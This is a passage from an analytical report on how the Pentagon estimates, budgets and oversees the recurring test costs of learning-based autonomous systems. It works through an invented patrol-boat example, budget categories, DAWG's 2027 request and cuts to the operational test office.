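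### The same boat at $120 million and $286 million

The two approaches produce very different totals for the patrol boat. Both estimates below cover only its software, and all the prices are invented. The $20 million for initial testing covers work left out of the $166 million, such as building the simulator, labelling the first test images and attacking the first release.

| | Testing as a one-off share | With recurring verification |
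|---|---|---|
| Development | $100 million | $100 million |
| Initial testing (20% of development) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Testing of releases over ten years | – | $166 million |
| Total | $120 million | $286 million |

In the second estimate, verification costs $186 million, or 186 per cent of development. The first estimate's verification scope is limited to testing before the boat enters service. It may price that testing correctly, so an honest estimator could sign it, but it is misleading when used to choose between boats. If a boat with simpler, hand-written software would cost $200 million over the same ten years, the learning-based boat looks $80 million cheaper under the first estimate and $86 million more expensive under the second.

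The larger figure is uncertain too. Estimators can show this with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change one assumption at a time and recalculate the total. GAO lists testing requirements among the assumptions that analysts often vary, and it rejects adding or subtracting an arbitrary percentage.

| Change to the second estimate | Total |
|---|---|
| None | $286 million |
| Officials accept reduced testing for three of the four yearly releases | $214 million |
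| A live mission costs $30,000 instead of $20,000 | $346 million |
| Each release needs 300 live missions instead of 150 | $405 million |
| The Navy issues eight releases a year instead of four | $411 million |
| The boat serves for 20 years instead of ten | $451 million |
| The Navy wants fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 missions, with the same share live | $1.4 billion |

An estimator could not produce this table from the first version. The only testing figure they could change is the 20 per cent, and raising it to 25 per cent would add just $5 million.

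Learning curves are poorly suited to estimating the cost of re-testing. Estimators use them for factory work, in which each doubling of output cuts the cost of a unit by a fixed percentage. GAO reserves them for continuous, largely manual work on a product that changes little from one batch to the next. Applying a cut of 10 per cent per doubling to the missions for the boat's 40 releases would lower the estimate by about a third, or $42 million. Practice may make each mission cheaper to run, but the number of missions depends on the failure rate that the Navy wants to rule out.

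### Attaching a confidence level

Several assumptions can go wrong together, so the next step is to consider their combined effect. GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* describes this as quantifying risk to find the level of confidence in the estimate, meaning the chance that the actual cost will be no higher than the estimate. This is different from the 95 per cent confidence that testers seek in a failure rate.

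Take two of the uncertainties in the table. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that officials will accept reduced testing for three releases a year. Suppose also that there is a 40 per cent chance that the simulator will disappoint, so that every release needs twice as many live missions as planned. If the two are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Total cost | Chance of costing no more than this |
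|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced testing, good simulator | 18% | $214 million | 18% |
| Reduced testing, poor simulator | 12% | $262 million | 30% |
| Full testing, good simulator | 42% | $286 million | 72% |
| Full testing, poor simulator | 28% | $405 million | 100% |

The estimate of $286 million has a confidence level of 72 per cent. The Navy would have to budget $405 million to reach 80 per cent, which means adding a risk allowance of about $120 million. The separate estimate of $120 million has a confidence level of zero because every possible outcome costs more, but a reader who saw only that figure could not know this.

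Real analyses combine dozens of uncertainties by drawing random values for each thousands of times. They must also consider whether the risks are connected. For example, officials would probably refuse to reduce testing if the simulator had performed poorly. If they always refused in that case, the chance of the $405 million outcome would rise from 28 to 40 per cent, and the confidence level of the $286 million estimate would fall to 60 per cent.

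### What independent estimates can correct

A second team that does not answer to the programme manager can catch some of these errors. GAO considers an independent cost estimate one of the most reliable checks. It reports that, historically, the further an estimating team is from the programme office, the higher its estimate. For defence programmes, the independent estimate is usually higher than the programme's own and tends to be closer to the final cost.

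GAO gives the example of a communications satellite system, the Advanced Extremely High Frequency system. In 2004 the programme office estimated that it would cost about $6 billion, assuming the new satellite would have ten times the capacity of its predecessor at half the cost and weight. The Pentagon's independent estimators looked at the weights of earlier satellites and found that engineers had reduced weight or increased capacity, but never both at once. They estimated a cost of $8.7 billion. The officials who approved production relied on the lower figure.

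The Congressional Budget Office also questioned the Navy's estimate for the Columbia class of submarines. The Navy assumed that these would be 19 per cent cheaper to build than attack submarines, after adjusting for weight. The office thought a figure of 8 per cent was more likely.

Both cases concern the cost of building hardware. They show that outsiders are good at challenging optimistic estimates for known work, but noticing that work is missing is a different skill. An independent team usually starts from the same technical description and ground rules as the programme office, so that the two estimates can be compared. If the patrol boat's description includes no releases after the first, the independent team might raise the cost of initial testing from $20 million to $30 million and still leave out the $166 million.

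Independent teams sometimes find items that a programme has overlooked, but their chances depend on how closely they look. GAO notes that some reviews examine only the most expensive or risky elements and accept the programme's figures for the rest. Such a review could easily miss a testing line that starts at a sixth of the total. The obvious remedy is for the independent team to check the description against the test requirements before it prices anything.

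### Whether it is too early to know

Programme officials can reasonably reply that nobody has trained the model at the start of a programme, so nobody knows where it will fail or how much testing it will need. GAO partly agrees, since it expects early descriptions of a programme to be imprecise and warns that pursuing too much detail too soon can make an estimate worse.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) does not accept a programme's immaturity as a reason to leave work out of its cost estimate. When the Census Bureau estimated the cost of letting people answer the 2020 census online, officials said the programme was not mature enough for a work breakdown structure. GAO answered that they should have drawn one up at the start and added detail as they learned more. The bureau later revised its estimate, and GAO found it much improved.

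The same answer works for the patrol boat. The Navy knows at the outset that the boat's surroundings and opponents will change and that it will have to retrain and retest the software in response, even though it cannot know whether each release will need 150 live missions or 300. A rough figure with a wide range would reflect that knowledge. Leaving the item out amounts to an estimate of zero, which the Navy knows is too low.

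A rough cost estimate is useful only if someone replaces it later. The leading companies that GAO studied reassess a product's business case at least every six months, and make their largest investments only after validating a basic working design. The Pentagon more often fixes a programme's cost, schedule and performance targets at the start.

Officials may also object that no earlier programme resembles theirs. The Pentagon put the cost of ALIS, the software that manages maintenance and supplies for the F-35 fighter, at about $16.7 billion over 56 years. Its estimators used the contractor's figures for materials and no historical costs, because they believed nothing comparable existed. GAO pointed out that the F-22 fighter also had a logistics system, although a simpler one, and that the Pentagon had been fielding versions of ALIS since 2010. A programme that issues regular releases soon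 has its own cost records. After a year, the patrol boat's estimators would have the actual cost of testing four releases.

Maven is a programme that uses AI to pick out potential targets in satellite and aerial images for people to assess. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get the technology quickly. They later studied what their AI purchases cost over time and used the results in a comprehensive estimate that includes sustainment. They also gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases, which is a cheap way to find out what testing involves. GAO does not report the estimate's total or the amount for testing, so an outsider cannot tell whether Maven's verification costs have become easier to see.

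## How budget categories separate or merge testing money

The patrol boat's estimators arrived at a single figure, $286 million, but Congress appropriates money for research, procurement and operations separately. A testing cost that the estimators have found can disappear again when budget officials sort it into these categories.

### Permitted uses and expiry dates

Federal law restricts each appropriation to the purposes Congress set for it. For a system already in service, the Pentagon's financial rules depend largely on whether a change improves the system's performance or only maintains it.

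| Category | What it would pay for on the patrol boat | Time to commit the money |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development, test and evaluation | Training a model to recognise a new class of vessel, and testing it | 2 years |
| Procurement | New cameras for every boat, and acceptance tests on delivery | 3 years (5 for shipbuilding) |
| Operation and maintenance | Repairing a fault, and checking that the boat performs as it did before | 1 year |

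Committing money means signing a contract or otherwise taking on a legal duty to pay. Once the money expires, officials cannot use it for new commitments, though they have five more years to pay bills on the old ones.

The time limit for using each year's money runs from 1 October, when the fiscal year begins, even if Congress passes the appropriation late. President Trump signed the 2026 defence appropriation on 3 February 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide*, a public copy of the White House's decisions on releasing money to agencies. By then, less than eight months remained to use the new operations money, almost 20 to use the research money and almost 32 to use the procurement money. A programme that tests one release a quarter would have reached its second release before the full-year appropriation became law.

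One software update can need all three kinds of funding. Suppose the boat's fifth release contains a retrained model that recognises fast attack craft, a repair to a navigation fault, and software for a new camera that the Navy is fitting to each hull. Development money pays for the model, maintenance money for the repair, and procurement money for the camera software. The same 150 live missions test all three, so someone has to divide the cost of those missions among the three categories.

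Retraining makes it harder to separate maintenance from development. A single training run may restore accuracy lost to drift, which looks like maintenance, and also teach the model to recognise a new class of vessel, which looks like development. Paying for it from the wrong category can break the law, so officials have good reason to choose the category before the boats sail.

### The boat's $16.6 million in each category

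Testing the boat's four yearly releases costs $16.6 million in the invented budget. Suppose the Navy puts all of it in the research account. The money remains available for two years, so a storm that delays the September trials until November does little harm. If the testing has its own line, Congress can see the amount and change it. But research funding for a weapon usually shrinks once production starts. By the boat's sixth year, officials would have to explain why a vessel in daily use still needs $16.6 million of research money, and they could not use that money to re-test a release that only repairs faults.

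Procurement money lasts longer, but it is tied to buying things. If the Navy buys five boats a year, $16.6 million of testing adds about $3.3 million to the apparent price of each one. That may tempt a budget official to cut the testing. The larger problem is that the procurement line ends when the Navy stops buying boats, but the software still needs testing.

Operations money suits a boat in service and can continue for as long as the Navy uses the boat, but each year's money expires in September. A contract signed before then can usually run into the next year, although crew time and fuel are charged to the year in which the boats sail. If the fourth release's trials slip into October, the new year's budget may have to cover up to $3.1 million in unplanned costs. The testing is also hard to find in the budget, because the same account, worth tens of billions of dollars, pays for fuel,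 repairs and base services.

The rules might split the cost. Suppose that each year two releases add abilities, one supports new cameras and one repairs faults, and that the research account also pays to maintain the simulator.

| Work | Category | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two releases with new abilities, and simulator upkeep | Research | $10.3 million |
| One release for new cameras | Procurement | $3.1 million |
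| One release that repairs faults | Operation and maintenance | $3.1 million |
| Total, after rounding | | $16.6 million |

The Navy still spends $16.6 million, but no budget line shows that total. A committee that studies the research account sees less than two-thirds of the cost. If the simulator fails its validation and the research releases need more live missions, the programme manager cannot pay for them with spare operations money, because moving money between accounts requires legal authority from Congress.

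Moving money within an account, which the Pentagon calls reprogramming, is easier up to a limit. Under guidance that the Senate Appropriations Committee published with the 2026 act, the department generally has to ask the defence committees before moving more than $15 million. The boat's $16.6 million would exceed that limit if it were in a single line, but each of the three parts falls below it. Splitting the cost therefore makes it harder for the manager to pool the money and easier for someone to take part of it without asking Congress.

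The guidance also requires quarterly reports on changes to procurement and research accounts, but only annual ones for operations. The committees could therefore learn about a cut to the re-testing of repairs later than they would learn about a cut to the re-testing of new abilities.

### Budget Activity 8

In fiscal year 2021 Congress began an experiment that avoids these divisions. The research account consists of numbered budget activities, from basic research to the improvement of systems in service. Budget Activity 8, for software and digital technology pilot programmes, allows a single line to pay for developing, buying and supporting software. If the patrol boat joined the pilot, nobody would have to sort a release into abilities, cameras and repairs, and two-year money could fund its testing throughout.

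Funding for the pilot has more than doubled in two years, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the list of research lines that goes to Congress with the president's budget. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) But the total is a poor guide to how many software programmes work this way, because in 2025 two-thirds of the money belonged to one line of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

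| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit fielding | 576.5 | 756.9 | 433.9 |
| All other lines | 290.0 | 860.4 | 1,552.2 |
| Budget Activity 8 in total | 866.4 | 1,617.3 | 1,986.1 |

Without that line, the pilot has grown more than fivefold but is still small. The Pentagon's whole research request has grown slightly faster, so the pilot's share of it would fall from 0.60 per cent in 2025 to 0.58 per cent in 2027.

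None of the five defence-wide lines in the 2027 request has testing in its name. They include $482 million for "enterprise platforms and capabilities" and $124 million for a command and control system, and the R-1 gives a single figure for each. Some of that money must pay for tests, but the R-1 does not separate that cost from the cost of writing or running the software.

Suppose that under the pilot, the patrol boat's budget line contained $10 million a year for new features and $16.6 million for testing. The manager could respond quickly to a bad trial by moving money from features to more missions, but could just as easily shift money from testing to features. Taking $5 million from testing would remove 250 of the year's 600 live missions and leave about 87 for each release. If the simulator then proved invalid, the live missions alone would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in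 30, compared with 1 in 50 under the original plan. Congress would see no change, because the line's total would still be $26.6 million.

An ordinary development line has the same weakness. In the traditional arrangement, however, a manager cannot spend operations money meant for re-testing on new features. This legal barrier exists for other reasons, but it gives the re-testing some protection. Budget Activity 8 removes the barrier for the life of the software.

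The Commission on Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform, which Congress created to review how the Pentagon budgets, favoured still more flexibility. Its final report of March 2024 recommended letting programmes use research, procurement or operations money for the full cycle of software work. The patrol boat's manager would then not have to decide which part of a release is maintenance. The change could also put one programme's testing in the research account and another's in operations, so an analyst comparing the two would have to search both accounts.

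A budget line can be flexible and still show what testing costs. Along with the R-1, the Pentagon sends Congress justification books, which can divide a line into projects. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Science and Technology* (2023), the entry for a single line, ran to 34 pages and listed yearly costs by project. A Budget Activity 8 programme could list re-testing as a project in the same way. Congress could then compare each year's plan with what the programme spent, and the manager could still move money. A complete life-cycle estimate would give Congress a figure to check both the plan and the spending against.

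The single budget line seems better for software that needs re-testing for decades, provided that the programme reports testing costs separately. With several budget categories, the money for testing may be in the wrong category or may have expired. A single line solves this problem, which better reporting cannot. Without separate reporting, however, it removes even the partial information about testing costs that several categories provide.

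### A $54.6 billion prototype line

The 2027 request contains a much larger merged line for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). This Pentagon organisation, which some officials call the Defense Autonomous Working Group, develops and buys drones and the software that lets them work together. It took over Replicator, an earlier effort to acquire thousands of cheap drones. The Department of War gives DAWG $225.9 million in 2026 and requests $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. The 2027 request for DAWG is almost as much as the Army and the Navy together request for all their research.

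Only $1 billion of this is discretionary money, which Congress provides in annual appropriation acts. The Pentagon wants the other $53.6 billion as mandatory money through reconciliation, a procedure that allows the Senate to pass budget bills by a simple majority. The column totals in the R-1 show that DAWG's 2026 money also came from reconciliation, through the law Congress passed in 2025, so the group would receive its first annual appropriation in 2027.

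Reconciliation changes what Congress and the public can see. According to the Congressional Research Service, the armed services committees write the defence part of a reconciliation bill, in place of the appropriations committees. The 2025 law provided money for broad purposes and particular weapons without assigning it to the usual accounts, and it came without the customary statement linking each provision to a budget line. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said the department wanted mandatory money partly for "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds". The law gave the department until September 2029 to obligate the money, well beyond the two years allowed for ordinary research money.

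All $54.6 billion is in one budget line, "advanced component development and prototypes". The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes much broader spending than the experimental models and trials that the name suggests.

| Purpose of the $53.6 billion | $ billion | What the overview describes |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and industrial demand | 16.85 | Buying uncrewed systems for air, land, surface and undersea use |
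| Counter-drone defences | 14.40 | Protecting more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.53 | Leased sites, container platforms and transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.50 | Software, control layers, interfaces and integration |
| Force generation | 4.32 | Personnel, exercises, integration and sustainment |

A line for prototypes would pay for finished drones, leases and training. The same overview includes $50 million to buy one medium uncrewed surface vessel, which matches its request for the Navy's "other procurement" account. The Pentagon would buy some uncrewed boats with procurement money and others, through DAWG, with research money. For these systems, readers can no longer tell from the budget category whether the money is for developing a vehicle or buying a fleet.

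None of the five purposes is testing. The closest is collaborative autonomy, whose description mentions "parallel development and test activities" for interfaces and mission control, which are exercised against real systems. Force generation includes exercises and system integration, which may produce evidence about how the software performs. The overview gives no amount for any of this work and refers readers to classified material for details.

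The public figures do not show how much testing DAWG plans. Testing may account for a large part of the $4.5 billion, the price of each drone may include the manufacturer's tests, and other accounts may also fund testing. But the Pentagon may have left testing out or set aside too little for it. Classified documents may give members of Congress a full breakdown. Even 1 per cent of the $53.6 billion would be $536 million, more than the operational test office's account received in 2025 or 2026.

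The public record does not identify any funding specifically for DAWG's testing, whose cost is hidden in a larger budget line. A future reader could not tell from these documents whether the Pentagon had cut that testing.

Missile defence shows that the Pentagon can separate testing in this part of the budget. The Missile Defense Agency requests $12.35 billion of research money for 2027. Four of its lines with "test" in their names, all in the same account and budget activity as DAWG's, total $1.23 billion, and another line has $519 million for targets. The largest test line received $989 million in 2026, including $530 million of one-time money, the same sum that the operational test office reported for the agency's tracking ships. The same budget layout would work for drones, though the proportion spent on testing would not carry over because missile trials are unusually expensive.

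### Less for independent judgement, more for test technology

While DAWG's request grew, the Pentagon asked for less for independent operational testing and far more for test technology. The Department of War lists these amounts for the main test lines outside the military services:

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |
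| Live fire testing (new defence-wide line) | – | – | 9.0 |
| Test and Evaluation Science and Technology | 304.6 | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| Central test investment | 803.8 | 807.5 | 1,153.8 |
| Joint test network | 192.3 | 439.7 | 234.7 |
| Developmental testing office | 36.2 | 37.0 | 35.1 |
| Total | 1,685.6 | 3,294.4 | 5,379.0 |

The operational test account, which pays for the operational test office's oversight and analysis, falls from 21 per cent of the total in 2025 to 2 per cent in the 2027 request. The Pentagon proposes to cut this account by two-thirds in one year. The science and technology line, which funds the development of new test methods and equipment, more than doubles. Testing therefore appears to be thriving if only the total is considered, but collapsing if only the operational test account is.

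The patrol boat's programme would still have to cover its own $16.6 million, although a better simulator or test range might make some of its missions cheaper.

The cut to the operational test account falls unevenly on its three parts:

- The main oversight line drops from $151.5 million to $101.4 million. In March 2024 the Pentagon had planned $137.8 million for this line in 2027, according to the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense* (2024).
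- Live-fire testing drops from $108.1 million to $11.0 million.
- A third line falls from $76.5 million to nothing. HigherGov's *Operational Test Activities and Analyses*, a commercial summary of budget documents, says that it supports the modernisation of test policy, processes and methods across the Pentagon.

Some of this money has moved to a new defence-wide line for live-fire testing, which has the same programme number as the old line but a different suffix for the office in charge. The new line accounts for $9.0 million of the $97.1 million that live-fire testing loses. Even with this line added back, the account is cut by 64 per cent.

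The rest is harder to trace. The science and technology line grows by $2.16 billion, nearly ten times the amount the operational test account loses, so it could easily absorb some of the office's former work. However, nothing in the R-1 connects the two changes, and the military services may pick up other tasks in their own budgets. The figures show a large cut to the independent office's account, but not an equal cut to operational testing, most of which the programmes pay for.

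Some of the growth in test technology funding is also for work other than autonomy. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Rumford, a Pentagon test official, described work on hypersonic weapons, autonomy, data analysis and electronic warfare. The 2023 entry for the science and technology line also included a project on nuclear testing. If autonomy received a quarter of the 2027 request, that would be about $960 million, but the public totals don't show whether its share is closer to a tenth, a quarter or a half.

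Funding for this line also varies widely from year to year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense recorded $463 million in 2022 and $972 million in 2023, and the request for 2024 was $345 million. The office then expected to need $250 million in 2027, but it now wants more than 15 times as much. A programme that relies on this line to fund a shared simulator for the next ten years is taking a risk, because the money for upkeep could shrink as quickly as it grew.

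Live-fire testing has already lost money requested for it through reconciliation. For 2026, the Department of Defense requested $318.1 million of annual money and $98.0 million of one-time money for the operational test account. HigherGov's *Live Fire Test and Evaluation* lists a request of $206.1 million for live-fire testing that year and funding of $108.1 million. The $98.0 million difference matches the one-time request, which suggests that the whole one-time request was for live-fire work. Congress added $18.0 million to the account's annual money, but the Pentagon's plan for spending the 2025 reconciliation law lists nothing for this account. Another account may have paid for some of the work, but this one funded the testing in the annual request and not the testing in the one-time request.

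### What Congress has done with the request

By 23 November 2026, nearly eight weeks into the fiscal year, Congress had not settled the 2027 appropriations. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). He expected a final defence total closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.45 trillion the Pentagon had requested.

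Committees in both chambers had worked mainly on the annual request. House appropriators released a bill of about $1 trillion in June (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed the president's discretionary request in its draft authorisation act. As of September, Congress had not passed that act either (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

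Congressional committees examine a programme more closely when it has its own line. The Pentagon requested $2.58 billion in annual funding for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House armed services committee proposed $2.44 billion, House appropriators proposed $2.54 billion, and the Senate armed services committee proposed the full amount. Each committee could weigh that one programme against others. They have fewer such choices with DAWG's line, because it combines drones, leases, defences and personnel.

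The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to the split between annual and one-time money, arguing that programmes needing steady funding belong in the annual budget. It reports that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 law's money almost a year after Congress passed it. It also notes that stopgap laws, which keep the government running when appropriations are late, do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation.

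The Senate Appropriations Committee's own bill moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into annual appropriations. *Defense, 2027*, its summary of the bill, includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If this comes on top of the $1 billion in the annual request, DAWG would have $4 billion, or 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted. The committee spread the money across the military services, which would replace one very large line with several smaller ones. That could make individual drone programmes easier to follow but DAWG's total, including any shared testing, harder to add up.

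Pentagon leaders kept pressing for the larger sum. In September DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, warned that its momentum would wane if it did not "get something". Breaking Defense calculated in *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* that the annual request alone would leave the group with less than 2 per cent of its plan. Marks declined to discuss particular programmes because all the group's systems are classified. In October the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, sought roughly $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported this as a one-time investment. The start-up money for Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command depends on the same uncertain bill, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues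 could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

A one-time purchase is poorly suited to software that needs testing for as long as it is in service. If Congress provided the $53.6 billion, the Pentagon could buy a large fleet in a few years but would then have to find money every year to re-test the fleet's software. If Congress provides only a few billion dollars, DAWG will have fewer drones to test but will have to choose between testing and buying within a much smaller budget.

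The test accounts depend less on reconciliation because the Pentagon included all of their 2027 money in its annual request. Without a reconciliation law, the science and technology line could receive $3.8 billion and DAWG $1 billion to $4 billion. The cut to the operational test account could also take effect unless appropriators reverse it. In the meantime, a stopgap law would normally continue annual funding at the previous year's rate. For the operational test account, that rate would be based on $336.1 million, three times the Pentagon's request. DAWG had no annual money in 2026, so there would be no funding for a stopgap law to continue.

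## Who pays for independent testers and test ranges

The operational test account mostly pays people to judge tests rather than to run them. Testing the patrol boat creates three separate bills:

- The programme bill covers the boat's own trials, including fuel, targets and the hours that range staff spend on them. The boat's programme office pays it.
- The range bill covers the ranges and simulators that many programmes share. The organisation that runs them pays it from its own appropriation.
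- The oversight bill covers the officials and analysts outside the Navy who approve the test plans and judge the results. The operational test office pays it.

The services divide the work differently. According to *Test and Evaluation Funding*, a page on AcqNotes, a reference website for acquisition staff, an Air Force programme office repays the test agency for the direct costs of a trial. The service's operational test centre has its own budget line and controls the money for operational tests, so a programme manager who runs short has less power to spend that money on something else.

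A cut to one budget need not change the others. If Congress closed the operational test office, the Navy could still run 600 live missions a year and the boat's budget would not change, but no independent office would judge whether the missions were realistic. If the Navy cut the range's maintenance instead, the programme would keep its $12 million for live missions but might wait months for a working radar. If the programme manager cancelled half the missions, the range and the operational test office would keep all their money but have fewer missions to measure and review.

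### What a range charges

The Pentagon's core set of test ranges and laboratories is called the Major Range and Test Facility Base. *Volume 11a* of the Department of Defense's financial regulations divides their costs between the user and the range. Its current chapter on ranges dates from December 2024.

| The boat's programme pays for | The range's own appropriation pays for |
|---|---|
| Civilian and contract labour on the trial | Administration, security and rent |
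| Targets and stand-ins for enemy equipment | Routine calibration and maintenance |
| Moving vessels and instruments into position | Replacing obsolete equipment |
| Anything the trial damages or uses up | Upgrades that no single user specifically needs |

Companies and other users from outside the Pentagon generally also pay a share of the overhead. Most ranges do not charge defence users for military labour, so a trial with sailors at the controls looks cheaper than the same trial with civilians. A few ranges finance themselves from fees through a working capital fund and must recover their full costs, even from defence users.

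In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2003, which became law in December 2002, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to aim, by fiscal year 2006, to fund the ranges' overhead entirely from central accounts and to charge defence users no more than direct costs. The Pentagon had adopted a similar policy for certain ranges in 1974. According to the Department of Defense's *Major Range and Test Facilities* (2005), the comptroller carried out the new law through a June 2004 memorandum that moved all overhead to direct appropriations from fiscal year 2006. Edwards Air Force Base, a major flight-test site, still divides costs this way.

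The pricing rule affects how much a programme manager wants to test. Suppose a range spends $30 million a year on overhead and hosts 2,000 missions. Sharing the overhead among users would add $15,000 to each mission, raising the price of the boat's live missions from $20,000 to $35,000. The programme's $12 million would then buy about 340 missions a year instead of 600, or roughly 85 for each release. Without a failure, 85 missions rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 29, compared with 1 in 50 for the planned 150.

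Under that rule, the manager would save $35,000 by dropping a mission, but the Pentagon would save only $20,000, because the range would still need its guards and radars. The price could also drive users away, which would raise it further. If the range hosted only 1,500 missions, the overhead would come to $20,000 a mission and the price would rise to $40,000.

Charging only direct costs removes this reason to test less, but it has drawbacks. Each extra mission wears equipment, and the regulations count the resulting maintenance as overhead, so a busy range has to seek more money in a budget where it competes with ships and aircraft. Managers also have little reason to leave scarce range time for others. And the boat's share of the overhead, $9 million a year in this example, appears in no budget for the boat, although the range would have to pay most of it even if the boat did not exist.

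Programmes must also pay the direct costs of tests they cancel or abort. If a retrained model is not ready on the day, the boat's manager still pays for the target vessels and instruments already in position. This discourages careless booking but also gives the manager a reason to test software that the engineers would rather hold back.

An equipment upgrade counts as overhead only if no user specifically needs it, so the first autonomy programme to need a new kind of target may have to buy it. Later programmes can then use it cheaply, so each manager has a reason to wait for another programme to buy it first. The regulations allow several users to share an investment, but all of them must approve the agreement before anyone commits money.

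The ranges still lack much of what autonomy programmes need. DOT&E wants the Pentagon to invest in a credible synthetic range, where an autonomous system's real software and hardware can run in simulated combat conditions. It also says the Navy will need approved stand-ins for swarms of uncrewed boats and aircraft to test shipboard lasers. If the patrol boat's simulator became part of a shared facility, its $4 million of yearly upkeep could move from the programme's budget to the range's. The boat would then look cheaper, even though someone would still have to secure funding for the simulator each year.

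### Certifying the test budget

The Test Resource Management Center oversees the Pentagon's test facilities as a whole. It runs the central investment programme and the test science and technology programme, both of which would grow under the 2027 request. Department of Defense rules require its director to approve any action that significantly changes what a major range can test.

The director can also object to test budgets. The U.S. Code's *Department of Defense Test Resource Management Center* requires every military department, and every Defense Agency with test duties, to send the director its proposed budget for testing, including modelling and simulation. These budgets cover the coming fiscal year and the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan. By 31 January the director must certify to the Secretary of Defense whether they are adequate and whether they give balanced support to a 30-year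 plan for test facilities.

This review could expose a hidden cost. If the Navy's budget paid for the patrol boat's trials but not for repairs to the range's ageing tracking radars, the director could refuse to certify it. Until the end of 2021, the Secretary would have had to report that refusal to Congress and explain how to correct the shortfall. That duty has lapsed, although it still appears in the text of the statute and only a note beneath records that it ended. The certification requirement remains in force, but Congress may never hear of a refusal.

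The review has other limits:

- Nothing in the section stops the Secretary from going ahead with a budget that the director has found inadequate.
- The director reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and so is not independent of the Pentagon's leadership.
- The certification concerns the budget of a whole department or agency. The Navy's test budget could be adequate overall and still leave the patrol boat short.
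- Congress removed the operational test office's budget from the process in November 2003, less than a year after creating it. The director therefore has no certification to withhold over the proposed two-thirds cut to that office's account.

The section covers all testing by the organisations it names, including trials of any autonomous system that the Army, Navy or Air Force buys, although it does not mention AI or autonomy. It names only military departments and Defense Agencies, so whether DAWG must submit a test budget depends on how the Pentagon classifies it.

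Congress has also tried to improve the figures behind these budgets. The 2003 act called for a single accounting system for all the Pentagon's test facilities by September 2006, so that officials could track the total cost of testing. A provision of December 2017, now a note in the U.S. Code, gave the Pentagon's senior test officials a year to meet new requirements on collecting cost data. With good records, the patrol boat's estimators could see what trials of similar systems had cost.

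### The resource table in a test plan

A test plan can reveal more than a departmental budget because it concerns a single programme. Under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 307*, operational testing of a major programme cannot begin until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has approved the plans in writing, including "the projected level of funding". The planners therefore have to set out what the trials need and how much money they expect to have. For one release of the patrol boat, the table might look like this, with invented figures:

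| Need | Cost | Who pays | Money secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 live missions | $3.0 million | Boat programme | $2.0 million |
| 2,845 simulated missions | $0.1 million | Boat programme | All |
| Validating the simulator | $0.5 million | Boat programme | None |
| Target vessels for ten weeks | Not priced | Fleet squadron | Agreed in principle |
| Analysts | $0.3 million | Navy operational testers | All |

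The table shows three problems before the live trials begin. The missing $1 million would pay for 50 live missions, and without them the trials could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 34. Nobody has paid to check the simulator that supplies 95 per cent of the missions. The squadron has promised vessels without knowing the cost, so it may withdraw them when its own budget tightens.

Reviewers do act on such gaps. In fiscal year 2025, the operational test office rejected two documents, both of which lacked resources to validate simulations. Rejection is a stronger sanction than refusing to certify a budget, because a major programme cannot start operational tests without approval.

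The legal requirement depends on a programme's size, not its technology, so it covers a large autonomy programme but might not cover an inexpensive patrol boat. DOT&E can also add smaller programmes to its oversight list. Its criteria include strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, and weapons that provide a critical capability or significantly change an existing system. An autonomous boat could easily qualify, but DOT&E would have to choose to include it and then find someone with the time and knowledge to read its plan.

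### The cut to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered an immediate reorganisation of the operational test office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. He limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). DefenseScoop reported that he also told contracting officials to end contract staffing within seven days, though The Washington Times (2025) reported that leaders could request a review for contractors they considered necessary.

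The Pentagon expected the order to save more than $300 million a year. The order removed 96 authorised civilian positions, which would save only $24 million even at an assumed, generous $250,000 each. Most of the rest would have to come from contracts and from activities the office manages, such as cyber assessments and research on protecting aircraft. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* put the office's cost at about $377 million, so the projected saving was roughly four-fifths of that. Congress nevertheless gave the operational test account almost as much in 2026 as in 2025.

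Published figures for the size of the staff before the cut range from 89 to 126, mainly because they count different things.

| Before | What the figure counts | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | Authorised civilian positions, filled or vacant | 30 | 76% |
| 118 | Civilian employees, according to a press report | 30 | 75% |
| 106 | Authorised civilian positions that were filled | 30 | 72% |
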